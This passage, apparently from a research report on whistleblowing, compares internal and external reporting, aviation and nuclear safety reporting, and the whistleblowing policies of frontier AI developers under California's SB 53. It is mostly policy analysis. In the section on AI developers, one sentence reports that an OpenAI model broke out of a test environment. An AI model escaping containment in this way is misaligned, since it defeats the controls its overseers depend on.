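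An internal report also warns the people it accuses. If the engineer complains to the manager who told her to leave out a test result, he can alter the logs or agree on a story with colleagues before an investigator asks for anything. Employees often turn to a confidential hotline too late for it to hide their identity. Of the 66 British cases that ended with internal audit, compliance or a hotline, only 12 had begun there. In most of the others, a manager already knew who had complained.

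The British callers also thought outside bodies responded better. The table shows the share who said their report had stopped the wrongdoing or led to an investigation they had confidence in.

| Recipient | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Line manager | 11% of 349 | 14% of 50 |
| Higher management | 20% of 153 | 13% of 113 |
| Internal audit, compliance or hotline | 38% of 21 | 31% of 26 |
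| Regulator | 53% of 19 | 59% of 32 |
| Other outside body, such as the police | 64% of 14 | 53% of 32 |

The numbers for outside bodies are small, and people with stronger evidence may be more likely to approach them. Almost all of the regulators' good results were also investigations. Over the first three attempts, callers said a regulator had stopped the wrongdoing in only two of 69 cases. Vandekerckhove and Phillips cite three earlier field studies that found no significant difference in effectiveness between internal and external reports. The advantage of regulators is therefore plausible but far from proven.

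Regulators took no action on 42 per cent of the concerns that whistleblowers raised with them first, 31 per cent of those raised with them on a second attempt and 28 per cent of those raised on a third. Reporting to the employer first may lead a regulator to take the concern more seriously, because it shows that the company knew about the problem and did nothing. However, there were so few cases that the pattern could be due to chance.

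The law can also push people towards the regulator. Since *Digital Realty v. Somers*, the Dodd-Frank Act has not protected employees who tell only their employer. *Internal Whistleblowers Make up Over 90% of Corporate Retaliation Cases* (Schweller, 2024) quotes former SEC commissioner Allison Herren Lee as saying that the ruling "created a perverse incentive" to sidestep a company's efforts to address its own problems.

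Employers make a similar complaint about rewards. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes research by the accounting scholar Ronghuo Zheng suggesting that oversized rewards can delay fixes by discouraging people from raising problems inside the company. The SEC's three-quarters figure suggests that insiders bypass the company less often than employers fear, although it covers only people who won awards. A reward programme could reduce the incentive to go to the regulator first by treating an insider's report to the regulator as if she had made it on the day she reported internally, provided she follows up within a few months.

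### Do internal reporters face more retaliation?

In *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, Kohn, Petit and colleagues examined eight years of retaliation cases under the Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley Acts. More than 90 per cent of the cases involved people who had reported internally. They conclude that people who report internally face higher rates of retaliation than those who report to the government. AIWI repeats the 90 per cent figure in its advice to staff at AI developers and warns that reporting internally may increase their risk.

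*Vast Majority of Corporate Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Stem from Internal Disclosures* is by researchers at Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a firm that represents whistleblowers, so they may have an interest in the conclusion. The bigger problem is that the share of retaliation cases that began with internal disclosures doesn't show how likely retaliation is after an internal report. Comparing the risks of internal and external reporting requires knowing how many people reported each way, including those who suffered no retaliation.

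In each row of this invented example, 1,000 people make a report.

| Told employer | Told regulator | Retaliation after telling employer | Retaliation after telling regulator | Internal share of retaliation cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 90 people (10%) | 10 people (10%) | 90% |
| 970 | 30 | 97 people (10%) | 9 people (30%) | 92% |
| 500 | 500 | 90 people (18%) | 10 people (2%) | 90% |

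Internal reporters account for at least 90 per cent of the cases in every row. Yet the two routes are equally risky in the top row, reporting to the regulator is three times as risky in the middle row, and reporting to the employer is nine times as risky in the bottom row.

Nobody knows which row best describes the companies in Kohn and colleagues' data, but about 90 per cent of the British callers and 97 per cent of the Australian public servants reported internally first. If American employees behave similarly, internal reporters would make up about 90 per cent of retaliation cases even if both routes carried the same risk. Kohn and colleagues' figure is even less informative if it includes people who reported internally and later went to the government.

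Internal reporting could still be more dangerous. An employer can't deliberately punish someone for a report it doesn't know about, so a regulator that keeps names secret may protect people well. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, however, found that external reporting was associated with more retaliation. But people who report externally have often tried to raise their concern several times already, and the risk seems to rise with each attempt. In the British cases where advisers recorded how managers had responded, the share of callers who were dismissed rose from 29 per cent after the first attempt to 37 per cent after the second and 44 per cent after the third. Some of the retaliation that seems to result from external reporting may therefore be part of a conflict that had already begun within the organisation.

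Kohn and colleagues use their figure to argue that Congress should extend Dodd-Frank's protection to internal reporters. That argument doesn't depend on the claim about rates, because the gap in the law matters if many internal reporters suffer retaliation, whether or not external reporters fare worse. But an insider deciding whom to tell needs to know how the rates compare, and the 90 per cent figure shouldn't influence her much.

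### Free choice, or the employer first

The EU Whistleblower Directive protects insiders whether they report first to their employer or go directly to a competent authority, although it requires member states to encourage internal reporting where the employer can deal with the breach effectively and the insider sees no risk of retaliation. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, explains that the directive also requires organisations with 50 or more staff to set up an internal channel. New York's Labor Law, by contrast, usually protects a report to a public body only if the employee has first tried to tell her employer.

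An employer-first rule lets a company correct a mistake before officials become involved. But the employee has to work out whether she told the right person and whether her case falls under an exception, and she could lose the law's protection if she gets either wrong. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warns that potential whistleblowers may not understand even the existing laws on disclosures to federal authorities. Such a rule might also encourage retaliation. Vandekerckhove and Phillips cite an Australian explanation that people who first report outside their employer suffer more retaliation because they have broken with the "proper channels" set out in law. Their own British results did not match the Australian ones, so this remains uncertain.

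Letting employees choose whether to report first to their employer or to the regulator could send regulators some problems that employers would have solved, but probably few, because most people report internally first even when no rule requires it. It also gives companies a reason to build internal channels that employees trust, since employees can go elsewhere. For AI developers, this looks like a better rule than requiring employees to report internally first.

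### When each order works better

If the danger is imminent, the insider has to consider how much time an internal report would use up. Suppose a developer plans to release a dangerous model in ten days. An engineer thinks that a regulator she told today would have a 50 per cent chance of stopping the release. The company's safety committee has a 30 per cent chance, and she would go to the regulator if the committee refused. If x is the regulator's chance of success by then, the chance of stopping the release is

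0.3 + 0.7x

If the committee answers within two days and x is still 40 per cent, reporting internally first gives her a 58 per cent chance. If it takes six days and x falls to 20 per cent, her chance is 44 per cent, and she should have gone to the regulator first. The two orders give her the same chance when x is about 29 per cent. Losing evidence would also lower x, so an internal report needs a short deadline.

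She could also tell both on the same day. If the employer and regulator decided independently, the chance of stopping the release would be 65 per cent, higher than if she told one before the other. But her employer would learn who she was, which might not happen if she told only the regulator.

If senior leaders ordered the wrongdoing, an internal report has little chance of stopping it and gives them time to prepare. Reporting internally makes more sense when leaders probably don't know about the problem and would want to fix it. AIWI suggests that insiders consider whether this is the case and how the company has treated people who raised concerns before. A good internal channel has staff who are independent of management and the legal department, and a company that takes the channel seriously measures how well it performs. If an employee can't find out who will read her report, she has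 good reason to start elsewhere.

The law may decide whom to tell first when practical considerations don't. In California, Section 1102.5 and SB 53 cover both internal and external reports, so the order seldom affects an employee's protection. An employee in New York who wants to warn a state agency about a dangerous model should usually try her employer first. If the same evidence suggests that the company misled investors, she needs to tell the SEC before the company retaliates, or she loses Dodd-Frank's protection. She might satisfy both laws by telling her supervisor and the SEC on the same day, but she should ask a lawyer before she tells either. Only 5 per cent of the British callers had sought the charity's advice before raising their concern with anyone.

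## Safety reporting in aviation, nuclear power and health care

Most of the insiders discussed so far accused somebody else. Regulators of dangerous industries also rely on people who report an error or a near miss, often their own. A pilot who misread an instruction and descended too early may be the only person who knows why it happened, and she is likely to explain it if she can be fairly sure of keeping her licence. A factory inspector whose manager orders him to approve a faulty aircraft needs protection from that manager rather than forgiveness, because he has made no mistake and the manager may decide his pay.

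When a pilot reports her own mistake, other pilots can learn from it without knowing who made it, so the recipient can delete every name. But if an inspector reports a manager's wrongdoing, nobody can stop the manager unless the recipient keeps his name in the report. Some events call for both an admission and a complaint, as when a mechanic forgets a bolt because a supervisor was hurrying him.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

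On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington. The plane descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone aboard. Investigators learned that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

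The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in spring 1975. It soon decided that people would report more freely to somebody else, since the FAA itself can fine pilots and suspend their licences. It chose NASA, the space agency, which also does aviation research and has no power to punish pilots. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976, and the FAA pays for it. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe what happens to a report:

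1. A pilot, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else fills in a form. A strip at the top holds the person's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. These reports keep their names.
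3. If a report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA removes the identifying details and alerts whoever can fix it, such as an airport.
4. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up details.
5. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter as a receipt and keeps no copy. It deletes everything else that could identify her or anyone she named.
6. Analysts code the most useful reports for a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

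The analysts who read the safety reports for NASA are pilots and retired controllers and mechanics, so they understand what the reports describe. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA does not let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

After step 5, the reporter holds the only proof that she reported. If the FAA learns of her mistake another way, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she produces the strip and meets the following conditions. She must have sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have noticed it. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years. These terms are much narrower than those of cartel leniency, which covers members who broke the law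 on purpose.

Accidents and crimes are presumably excluded because investigators need names and evidence, and because filing a report should not give an offender immunity. The exclusion makes the system poorly suited to accusing anyone. Suppose a mechanic reports that her manager tells staff to skip inspections. NASA would delete the manager's name, and the FAA could not use her report to punish him. If her report described a crime, such as falsifying records, NASA would forward it with her name attached. NASA advises people not to send such reports.

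According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. That record probably matters more to pilots than the wording of the promise of confidentiality, because they can ask colleagues whether reporting ever hurt them.

### What more than two million reports can show

NASA has received more than 2.3 million aviation safety reports. In April 2026 it said it generally received over 10,000 a month, although it received 8,846 in February. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 53 per cent of the February reports, and mechanics sent 3 per cent.

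Report counts do not measure how dangerous flying is. The FAA warns against using them to identify trends, because most reports are never checked and an unknown share of incidents goes unreported. Flight recorders show that even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. The annual total fell by 39 per cent, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

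A rise in reports is just as hard to interpret. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'* reports that NASA welcomed the 2023 surge as a good sign. It may have been, but the 106,087 reports that year only brought the total back to roughly its 2019 level.

Even a single report can show that a hazard exists and how it misleads people. After an alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport in 2023, the airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. NASA also credits its aviation safety reporting system with considerable influence on a 1981 rule that bars crews from non-essential activity at critical stages of a flight. The system has no authority to correct hazards, but it has issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA accepts that the number of accidents these alerts prevented cannot be known.

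### Pressure on Boeing's inspectors

Aviation has been much less successful at protecting people who object to what their employer is doing. The FAA delegates some of its checks to manufacturers. At Boeing, more than 1,000 employees inspect aircraft, approve designs and witness tests on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing pays them and decides their promotions.

In August 2020 the FAA proposed to fine Boeing $1.25 million for pressuring these employees. Insurance Journal's *Boeing Facing $1.25M Fine by FAA for Undue Pressure* (2020) reports that the allegations involved at least four managers at the South Carolina factory. According to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020), the FAA alleged that managers had harassed staff to inspect faster and threatened to replace them. Boeing also allegedly declined to interview a well-qualified manager for a promotion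 after the manager reported undue pressure. Boeing called the proposed fines a "clear and strong reminder of our obligations".

John Barnett, a former quality manager at the same factory, had complained to OSHA that Boeing retaliated against him for raising safety concerns. Wilson and colleagues report that OSHA took nearly four years to investigate. Another three years passed before lawyers questioned him under oath, and he died by suicide on the third day of questioning. Joshua Dean, a quality auditor at Boeing's supplier Spirit AeroSystems, had also raised concerns about production. After he died of an illness in 2024, ten more Boeing employees spoke publicly. Wilson and colleagues argue that Boeing could dismiss each complaint separately because the whistleblowers didn't know about one another. An escrow might have helped them, but it would not have shortened the seven years that Barnett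 waited.

After the 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture. The panel conducted more than 250 interviews and finished in February 2024, and its findings appear in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. Boeing had moved the FAA's delegates out of the design teams and given them an ombudsperson, which reduced opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. Some delegates said their bosses treated them differently or changed their assignments after they raised concerns.

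The panel found similar problems in the reporting channels for all staff:

- Employees did not know which of several reporting systems to use, and distrusted the anonymity of Speak Up, the one Boeing preferred.
- Most took their concerns to a manager, but Boeing did not consistently record what managers heard.
- A manager who decided someone's pay could also be asked to investigate that person's report.
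- Boeing did not consistently tell people what had happened to their reports.

Boeing's slogan for staff was "Seek, Speak & Listen", but the panel saw much attention to speaking and little to seeking or listening. Product safety accounted for about 4 per cent of executives' annual incentive award for 2022.

While the panel was finishing its work, a door plug covering an unused exit blew off a Boeing 737 at 14,830 feet. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) found that four bolts were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. Workers had opened the plug at the factory without creating the required record, so nobody inspected it after it was closed. None of the workers who gave statements said they knew who had opened or closed it.

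This accident is weaker evidence about retaliation than it may seem. The NTSB blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and did not conclude that anyone had stayed silent out of fear. Records showed that workers had been failing to follow the parts-removal procedure properly for at least ten years. The FAA had accepted Boeing's remedies, but they had not worked. Another warning might have achieved little unless Boeing or the FAA had handled it better than the earlier ones.

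Pressure on the FAA's delegates continued during the panel's review. In September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It found, among other violations, that a Boeing employee had pressed a delegate to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, even though the delegate had decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. According to a statement at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, the FAA had given Boeing 90 days to plan its response to the panel instead of the recommended six months.

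### When the treatment of staff becomes a nuclear safety matter

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regards how a plant treats people who raise concerns as evidence about the plant's safety. Anyone can report a suspected failing at a plant through the NRC's allegation programme, without having to prove it. NRC staff decide whether to inspect, investigate or ask the plant's owner for an explanation, and they tell the person who made the report what they found. Asking the owner is quick, but it may reveal who raised the concern.

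An employee who suffers retaliation can seek her job back or compensation through the Department of Labor. The NRC can't order either remedy, but it can separately fine the plant's owner. In 1996 the NRC also said it expected every plant to maintain a "safety-conscious work environment", in which employees can raise safety concerns with managers and the NRC without fear of retaliation. Unlike the ban on retaliation, this policy isn't binding.

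The Millstone plant in Connecticut shows what the NRC can do when it treats this as a safety problem. Northeast Utilities, whose employee appears in Dyck and colleagues' fraud study, owned the plant. George Galatis, an engineer, objected to how Millstone moved hot fuel from a reactor into a storage pool during refuelling, and he raised the matter inside the company for well over a year before going to the NRC. *Time* put the story on its cover in March 1996, and by the end of that month all three reactors were shut down because of safety problems.

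That October the NRC ordered Northeast Utilities to produce a plan for handling employees' concerns and to pay for an independent organisation to monitor it. The first reactor restarted in 1998. A reactor that isn't running earns nothing, so the owner had a strong financial reason to convince the NRC that its staff could speak freely. Any award to a single whistleblower would have put much less pressure on the company.

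### Guardians in English hospitals

Staff in England's National Health Service (NHS) can raise concerns with a Freedom to Speak Up guardian inside their own organisation. Between 2005 and 2009, patients at Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust, suffered serious neglect. A public inquiry led by the barrister Robert Francis found that staff had raised concerns without effect. In a second review, in 2015, he recommended a guardian for every trust and an independent national officer to support the guardians.

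A nurse who thinks her ward is unsafe can speak to the guardian in confidence without going through her manager. The guardian helps her explain the problem, takes it to someone who can act on it, and watches for retaliation. Guardians don't normally investigate. They accept concerns of any kind, so the nurse doesn't have to decide whether hers is a safety report or a grievance.

Freedom to Speak Up guardians in the NHS now receive tens of thousands of cases a year, many of them about colleagues' behaviour rather than patients' safety. As with the pilots' reports, an increase may mean that staff trust the channel more or that there are more problems to report. The NHS staff survey separately measures two possible deterrents, fear of speaking up and doubt that anything will change. More staff say they feel safe raising concerns than say they are confident that their organisation would address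 them. Guardians can reduce the fear fairly directly, but they have no budget to fix problems such as a shortage of nurses.

In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended closing the national office that trains and supports guardians, and the government agreed. Trusts are to keep their guardians, but a guardian may have to challenge the executives who employ her, which will be harder without the support of an independent national body.

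### What would work at AI developers

A near-miss system for AI developers would warn companies about dangers that others had narrowly escaped, the kind of warning that might have helped TWA's passengers. Developers train models in similar ways and run similar tests, so one company's near miss may be another's next accident. If a model breaks out of a test environment, as OpenAI's did before it reached Hugging Face, engineers elsewhere need to know which safeguard failed. Engineers also have the expertise to explain such failures and to learn from other companies' accounts. These reports would be voluntary and separate from the incident reports that AI laws require companies to file.

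The source of a report would be much harder to hide in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same routes, but only a few companies train frontier models, and their engineers know roughly what their rivals are working on. Readers may be able to identify the company from a detailed account of a failed test even if its name is deleted. The recipient could wait some months or combine several accounts before publishing, but a delay would leave other developers exposed to the same problem.

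Competition also makes reporting harder for AI developers, because a useful account of a failure may reveal how a company trains its models, and a rival could use even a vague one to embarrass it. Airlines compete too, but a pilot's account of a misread instruction contains few commercial secrets.

The FAA's offer to pilots has no equivalent in AI either. The offer works because the FAA can suspend a pilot's licence and can therefore promise not to. AI engineers don't need a licence, and their employer is most likely to punish them for a mistake. A government body could promise confidentiality, but AI companies would have to promise not to punish honest errors.

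A new system would also receive few reports. If it received 500 a year and issued alerts at NASA's rate, it would issue about two alerts a year. Staff would therefore have to examine each report more closely than NASA examines most of its own, and follow up promising ones rather than wait for a pattern to appear.

Unsettled safety standards hinder near-miss reports less than they hinder accusations. A pilot knows what altitude she should have kept, but an AI researcher who sees a model behave oddly may not know whether anything has gone wrong. The researcher can still describe what happened and let others compare it with their own results. To accuse a manager of ignoring a danger, the researcher has to say what a responsible manager would have done, and experts may disagree about that.

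For accusations, the Boeing case is the closest parallel to AI developers. A developer's safety testers, like the FAA's delegates, can hold up a product that their employer wants to release, and the employer decides their pay and next assignment. One AI employee quoted by Wilson and colleagues expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", and some of the delegates described much the same. But the delegates act for a regulator that can fine Boeing for interfering with them. SB 53 provides no such fine, and no American regulator has power over AI developers comparable to the NRC's power to keep the Millstone plant shut until its owner had dealt with the problem.

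## Internal channels at AI developers

Boeing's staff did not know which of the company's reporting systems to use and distrusted the one it preferred. Frontier AI developers also run internal channels, and California's SB 53 has set a minimum standard for those at the largest developers since January 2026.

### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 places the main duty on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees, the staff responsible for critical safety risks, can report anonymously. The process covers the same dangers and breaches of SB 53 as the law's protection against retaliation.

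Every month, the company must tell the person who made the report how its investigation is progressing and what it has done in response, so an anonymous channel needs two-way messaging.

At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but this duty does not cover an officer or director whom the employee has accused. Read literally, the exception lets the company withhold the report from the accused person but does not require it to. The law also does not require a separate route for such complaints, for example to non-executive directors, so people who work for the chief executive may investigate a complaint against him.

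Every frontier developer, large or not, must tell covered employees about their rights. It can either post a permanent notice in its workplaces and give new and remote staff an equivalent notice, or send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and have them acknowledge it.

SB 53 does not specify who should investigate reports, how independent the investigators must be or when they must finish. A company could apparently comply with a hotline run by its own lawyers, as long as it sends the monthly updates. The fines of up to $1 million do not apply to breaches of these duties. A court can award legal fees to someone who sues successfully over a breach, but an employee who reported anonymously is unlikely to sue over a missing update.

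### What companies have published

In July 2025, OpenAI was the only company assessed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) that had published its full whistleblowing policy, which it did after the press exposed its restrictive exit agreements. In December 2025, Anthropic published a narrower policy covering suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's public safety framework. The table compares OpenAI's three-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) with its 13-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) and with Anthropic's policy as described in AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

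| | OpenAI, October 2024 | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Breaches of law or company policy | Misconduct; AI safety concerns | Breaches of the RSP |
| Who may report | Officers, employees and extended workers | Anyone providing services to OpenAI; former staff where EU law requires it | Employees and board members; apparently research partners |
| Who receives reports | Managers, HR, Legal or an anonymous line | The same, plus Compliance, which runs the anonymous line | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or Anthropic's president if the report is about that officer |
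| An objection to a product launch | Goes to the team responsible for the launch | Compliance can review it with experts | Covered only if the launch breaches the RSP |
| Checks on how well the policy works | None mentioned | None mentioned | Monitoring, with internal and external reviews |

Under OpenAI's 2024 policy, complaints about a launch went to the people who had made the launch decision. Under the revised policy, a separate team reviews them, though its review has limits.

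Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026 and posted the new version in March. According to Anthropic (2026), the revision adds reporting channels and lets employees ask informally about possible violations. This should help people who are unsure whether they have anything to report. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* also lists a general forum for safety suggestions and an emergency system for harmful uses of its services.

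Anthropic's published policy covers only breaches of the RSP, so changing the RSP changes what staff can report under it. Anthropic rewrote the RSP in the same month. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urges the company to restore earlier commitments to pause development that the rewrite weakened. An employee who would once have reported a failure to pause may now have no breach to report. Anthropic has other policies for misconduct outside the RSP, but it had not published them when AIWI reviewed this one.

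The other large developers have published less. In June 2026, AIWI's *AI Companies*, the page for its campaign to get whistleblowing policies published, still listed OpenAI's policy as the only complete one. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had disclosed that they had policies, but not enough for outsiders to evaluate them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said it kept its policy private because it "only applies to xAI employees". That is a weak reason, since OpenAI published its policy, which also applies to its own personnel. The institute advises the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud to establish a whistleblowing policy and publicise it.

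### A test result missing from a safety document

Suppose a tester at OpenAI finds that a new model gives substantial help with a dangerous task. The safety document published with the model leaves the result out, and she doesn't know whether this was deliberate.

OpenAI's 2026 policy encourages staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussion, because resolving them often takes a lot of context. Staff can also go to Compliance or the anonymous Integrity Line at any time. OpenAI says it cannot use the line's metadata to identify people who don't give their names, and promises to send them any questions through the line.

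If only a few people saw the result, the details of a tester's anonymous report may still identify her. OpenAI's 2024 policy prohibited staff from trying to find out who had made an anonymous report, but the 2026 policy does not. It promises to respect her request for anonymity, but only its appendix for the European Union forbids OpenAI to disclose identifying details without her consent. On this point, a tester in San Francisco has a weaker promise than she had under the shorter 2024 policy.

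OpenAI must then decide what kind of report it has received. Misconduct includes breaking AI safety laws and intentionally breaking company policy on AI safety. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk would break SB 53, so the omission could be misconduct. It could also be an "AI Safety Concern", a category whose examples include gaps in launch processes and failures to follow OpenAI's public safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The choice between the two determines almost everything that follows, but the policy does not explain who makes it or whether a report can be both.

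| Stage | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | OpenAI aims for two business days | No time limit |
| Who handles it | Usually an investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance, with subject-matter experts |
| What they try to establish | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people are deciding on sufficient information |
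| Board involvement | Possible notice to the Audit Committee | Possible escalation to the Safety and Security Committee |
| News for the tester | An update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | A message when the review ends |
| Later contact | Possible 30 to 45 days after closure, for certain concerns | None described |

OpenAI states that its review of a safety concern is "not considered a formal investigation". If Compliance learns that senior managers knew about the result and chose to leave it out, it could close the review because the right people had made the decision with sufficient information. If the managers had never seen the result, Compliance would have a reason to escalate. A deliberate omission by senior staff could therefore receive less attention than an accidental one. The tester would have a strong argument for treating the omission as misconduct if she described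 it as a possible breach of SB 53.

A misconduct investigation also has gaps. The investigator takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on an outcome, but the policy does not specify who that is if the order came from the top of the company. It has no procedure for preserving the test logs, correcting the published document or delaying a release in the meantime. The tester cannot appeal. OpenAI "may" contact her later to ask about retaliation, but the examples it gives are complaints about retaliation, discrimination, harassment and hostile workplaces.

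She has two protections that do not depend on how OpenAI classifies her report. If she is a covered employee, SB 53 entitles her to monthly updates. The policy also lets her go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first, and it names the California attorney general's hotline. According to OpenAI (2026), confidentiality agreements still forbid staff to reveal trade secrets except in a protected disclosure.

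### How outsiders rate the policies

AIWI evaluated OpenAI's 2024 policy with help from whistleblowing scholars and lawyers, including Wim Vandekerckhove, who co-wrote the study of the British advice line. It sent 13 recommendations to OpenAI's leadership and discussed them with the company. In a preliminary assessment of the 2026 policy, AIWI found that OpenAI had significantly or partly addressed eight of the recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI called the 2026 policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer.

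This praise comes from a campaigner. AIWI has been pressing developers to publish their policies since July 2025, so it benefits from showing both that companies respond and that they have more to do. It discloses its contacts with OpenAI and OpenAI's statement that the revision was already under way when the recommendations arrived. The count of eight is also generous, because it includes partial fixes. One of the three critical improvements, the new set of deadlines, applies only to misconduct.

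AIWI also found that the policy omits several of SB 53's requirements, including the monthly updates, the quarterly reports to officers and directors, and the notice of rights. OpenAI may meet these requirements in practice, and must do so even if its policy omits them. AIWI also counts a separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders among the missing requirements, but SB 53 doesn't require one. It only provides that the quarterly reports need not be shared with the accused leader.

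AIWI suggests that OpenAI may regard all its employees as covered by SB 53, because it opens its anonymous line to all personnel. But a company can let everyone use its hotline without accepting that everyone has rights under the law, so an employee outside the safety teams should not rely on that inference.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, scored nine companies' policies item by item for the 2026 index. Seven outside experts then graded each company's governance using these scores and other evidence, collected up to 3 June 2026. The table gives the scores out of ten for four parts of the whistleblowing assessment. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral scored zero on all four.

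| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation process | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Oversight of the system itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all received full marks for protecting people who report breaches of a safety framework. OpenAI scored two out of ten for protecting people who report deception or suppressed test results. The tester's case helps explain this low mark, because none of the examples of a safety concern in its policy describes a missing result.

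Some of OpenAI's scores are hard to reconcile with its policy. The Future of Life Institute's index gave the company ten for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, but the policy contains no such channel. The index gave it zero for protecting reports about AI risk to outside bodies, although the policy protects reports to any authorised government agency and mentions catastrophic safety issues. The index also drew on a survey of companies, which may account for some of the difference. Google DeepMind scored ten for protecting disclosures to the media, but nobody can check this score because no complete policy has been published. The scores are good enough to separate the four leading companies from the rest, but not to rank those four.

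All nine companies scored zero on measuring whether their reporting system works, having it independently certified, and monitoring for retaliation for a year after an investigation.

The index also considers how companies have treated people who spoke up. Meta's policy scores are reasonable, but the institute thinks the company's conduct undermines them. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director at Facebook, wrote a critical memoir, Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting it or disparaging the company. She faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement she had signed on leaving. OpenAI released most of its former staff from this kind of clause in 2024.

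The institute found no public reports of whistleblowing or retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Their employees may have had nothing to complain about, but they may also have kept quiet, and none of the three companies scored any points for its investigation process.

### Whether staff know and trust the channels

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers, and found that a large share did not know of or understand their company's internal reporting system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or that the channel was a trap. One respondent to its anonymous survey found it "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. A former insider said managers would automatically learn if someone had taken training on internal whistleblowing. If so, the company was discouraging people from learning how to report.

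AIWI does not give figures for these findings, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblower charity probably trust their employers less than their colleagues do. But the findings fit the larger survey of US federal employees, many of whom also worried about not knowing whom to tell.

A larger survey may give firmer numbers. AIWI designed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it, and opened it to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns employees have, what stops them from raising those concerns and which channels they would use. AIWI was still inviting responses in June 2026.

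AIWI cannot easily verify that anonymous respondents work at these companies, so it plans to use controlled recruitment and questions that only insiders could answer. It promises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, and this contradiction could deter the most careful insiders. The survey may also attract people with grievances, so its results will be more useful for identifying obstacles than for estimating how many employees face them.

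Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, says in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that an AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign, which had included asking the company's employees about internal channels. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it. Koch's account is the only public evidence of the letter, and the company might have objected to how AIWI contacted its staff rather than to publishing a policy. Transformer also asked Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, whether they would publish their policies, and neither replied.

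Staff also learn from how their employer treats leaks. AIWI has used press reports to summarise 16 anonymous disclosures from March 2025 to February 2026, including six about OpenAI and five about xAI. According to one summary, OpenAI built a tool that searches internal Slack messages and email to identify which employees had access to leaked information. A company can have good reasons to investigate leaks, but an employee who knows about such a tool will want a firm promise that nobody will use it on reports to the Integrity Line. The ban in OpenAI's 2024 policy was close to such a promise.

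According to another summary, xAI's safety team raised concerns internally about exposure to child sexual abuse material, without result. AIWI did not ask any of the companies to confirm these accounts.

### Six named cases and a 100 per cent success rate

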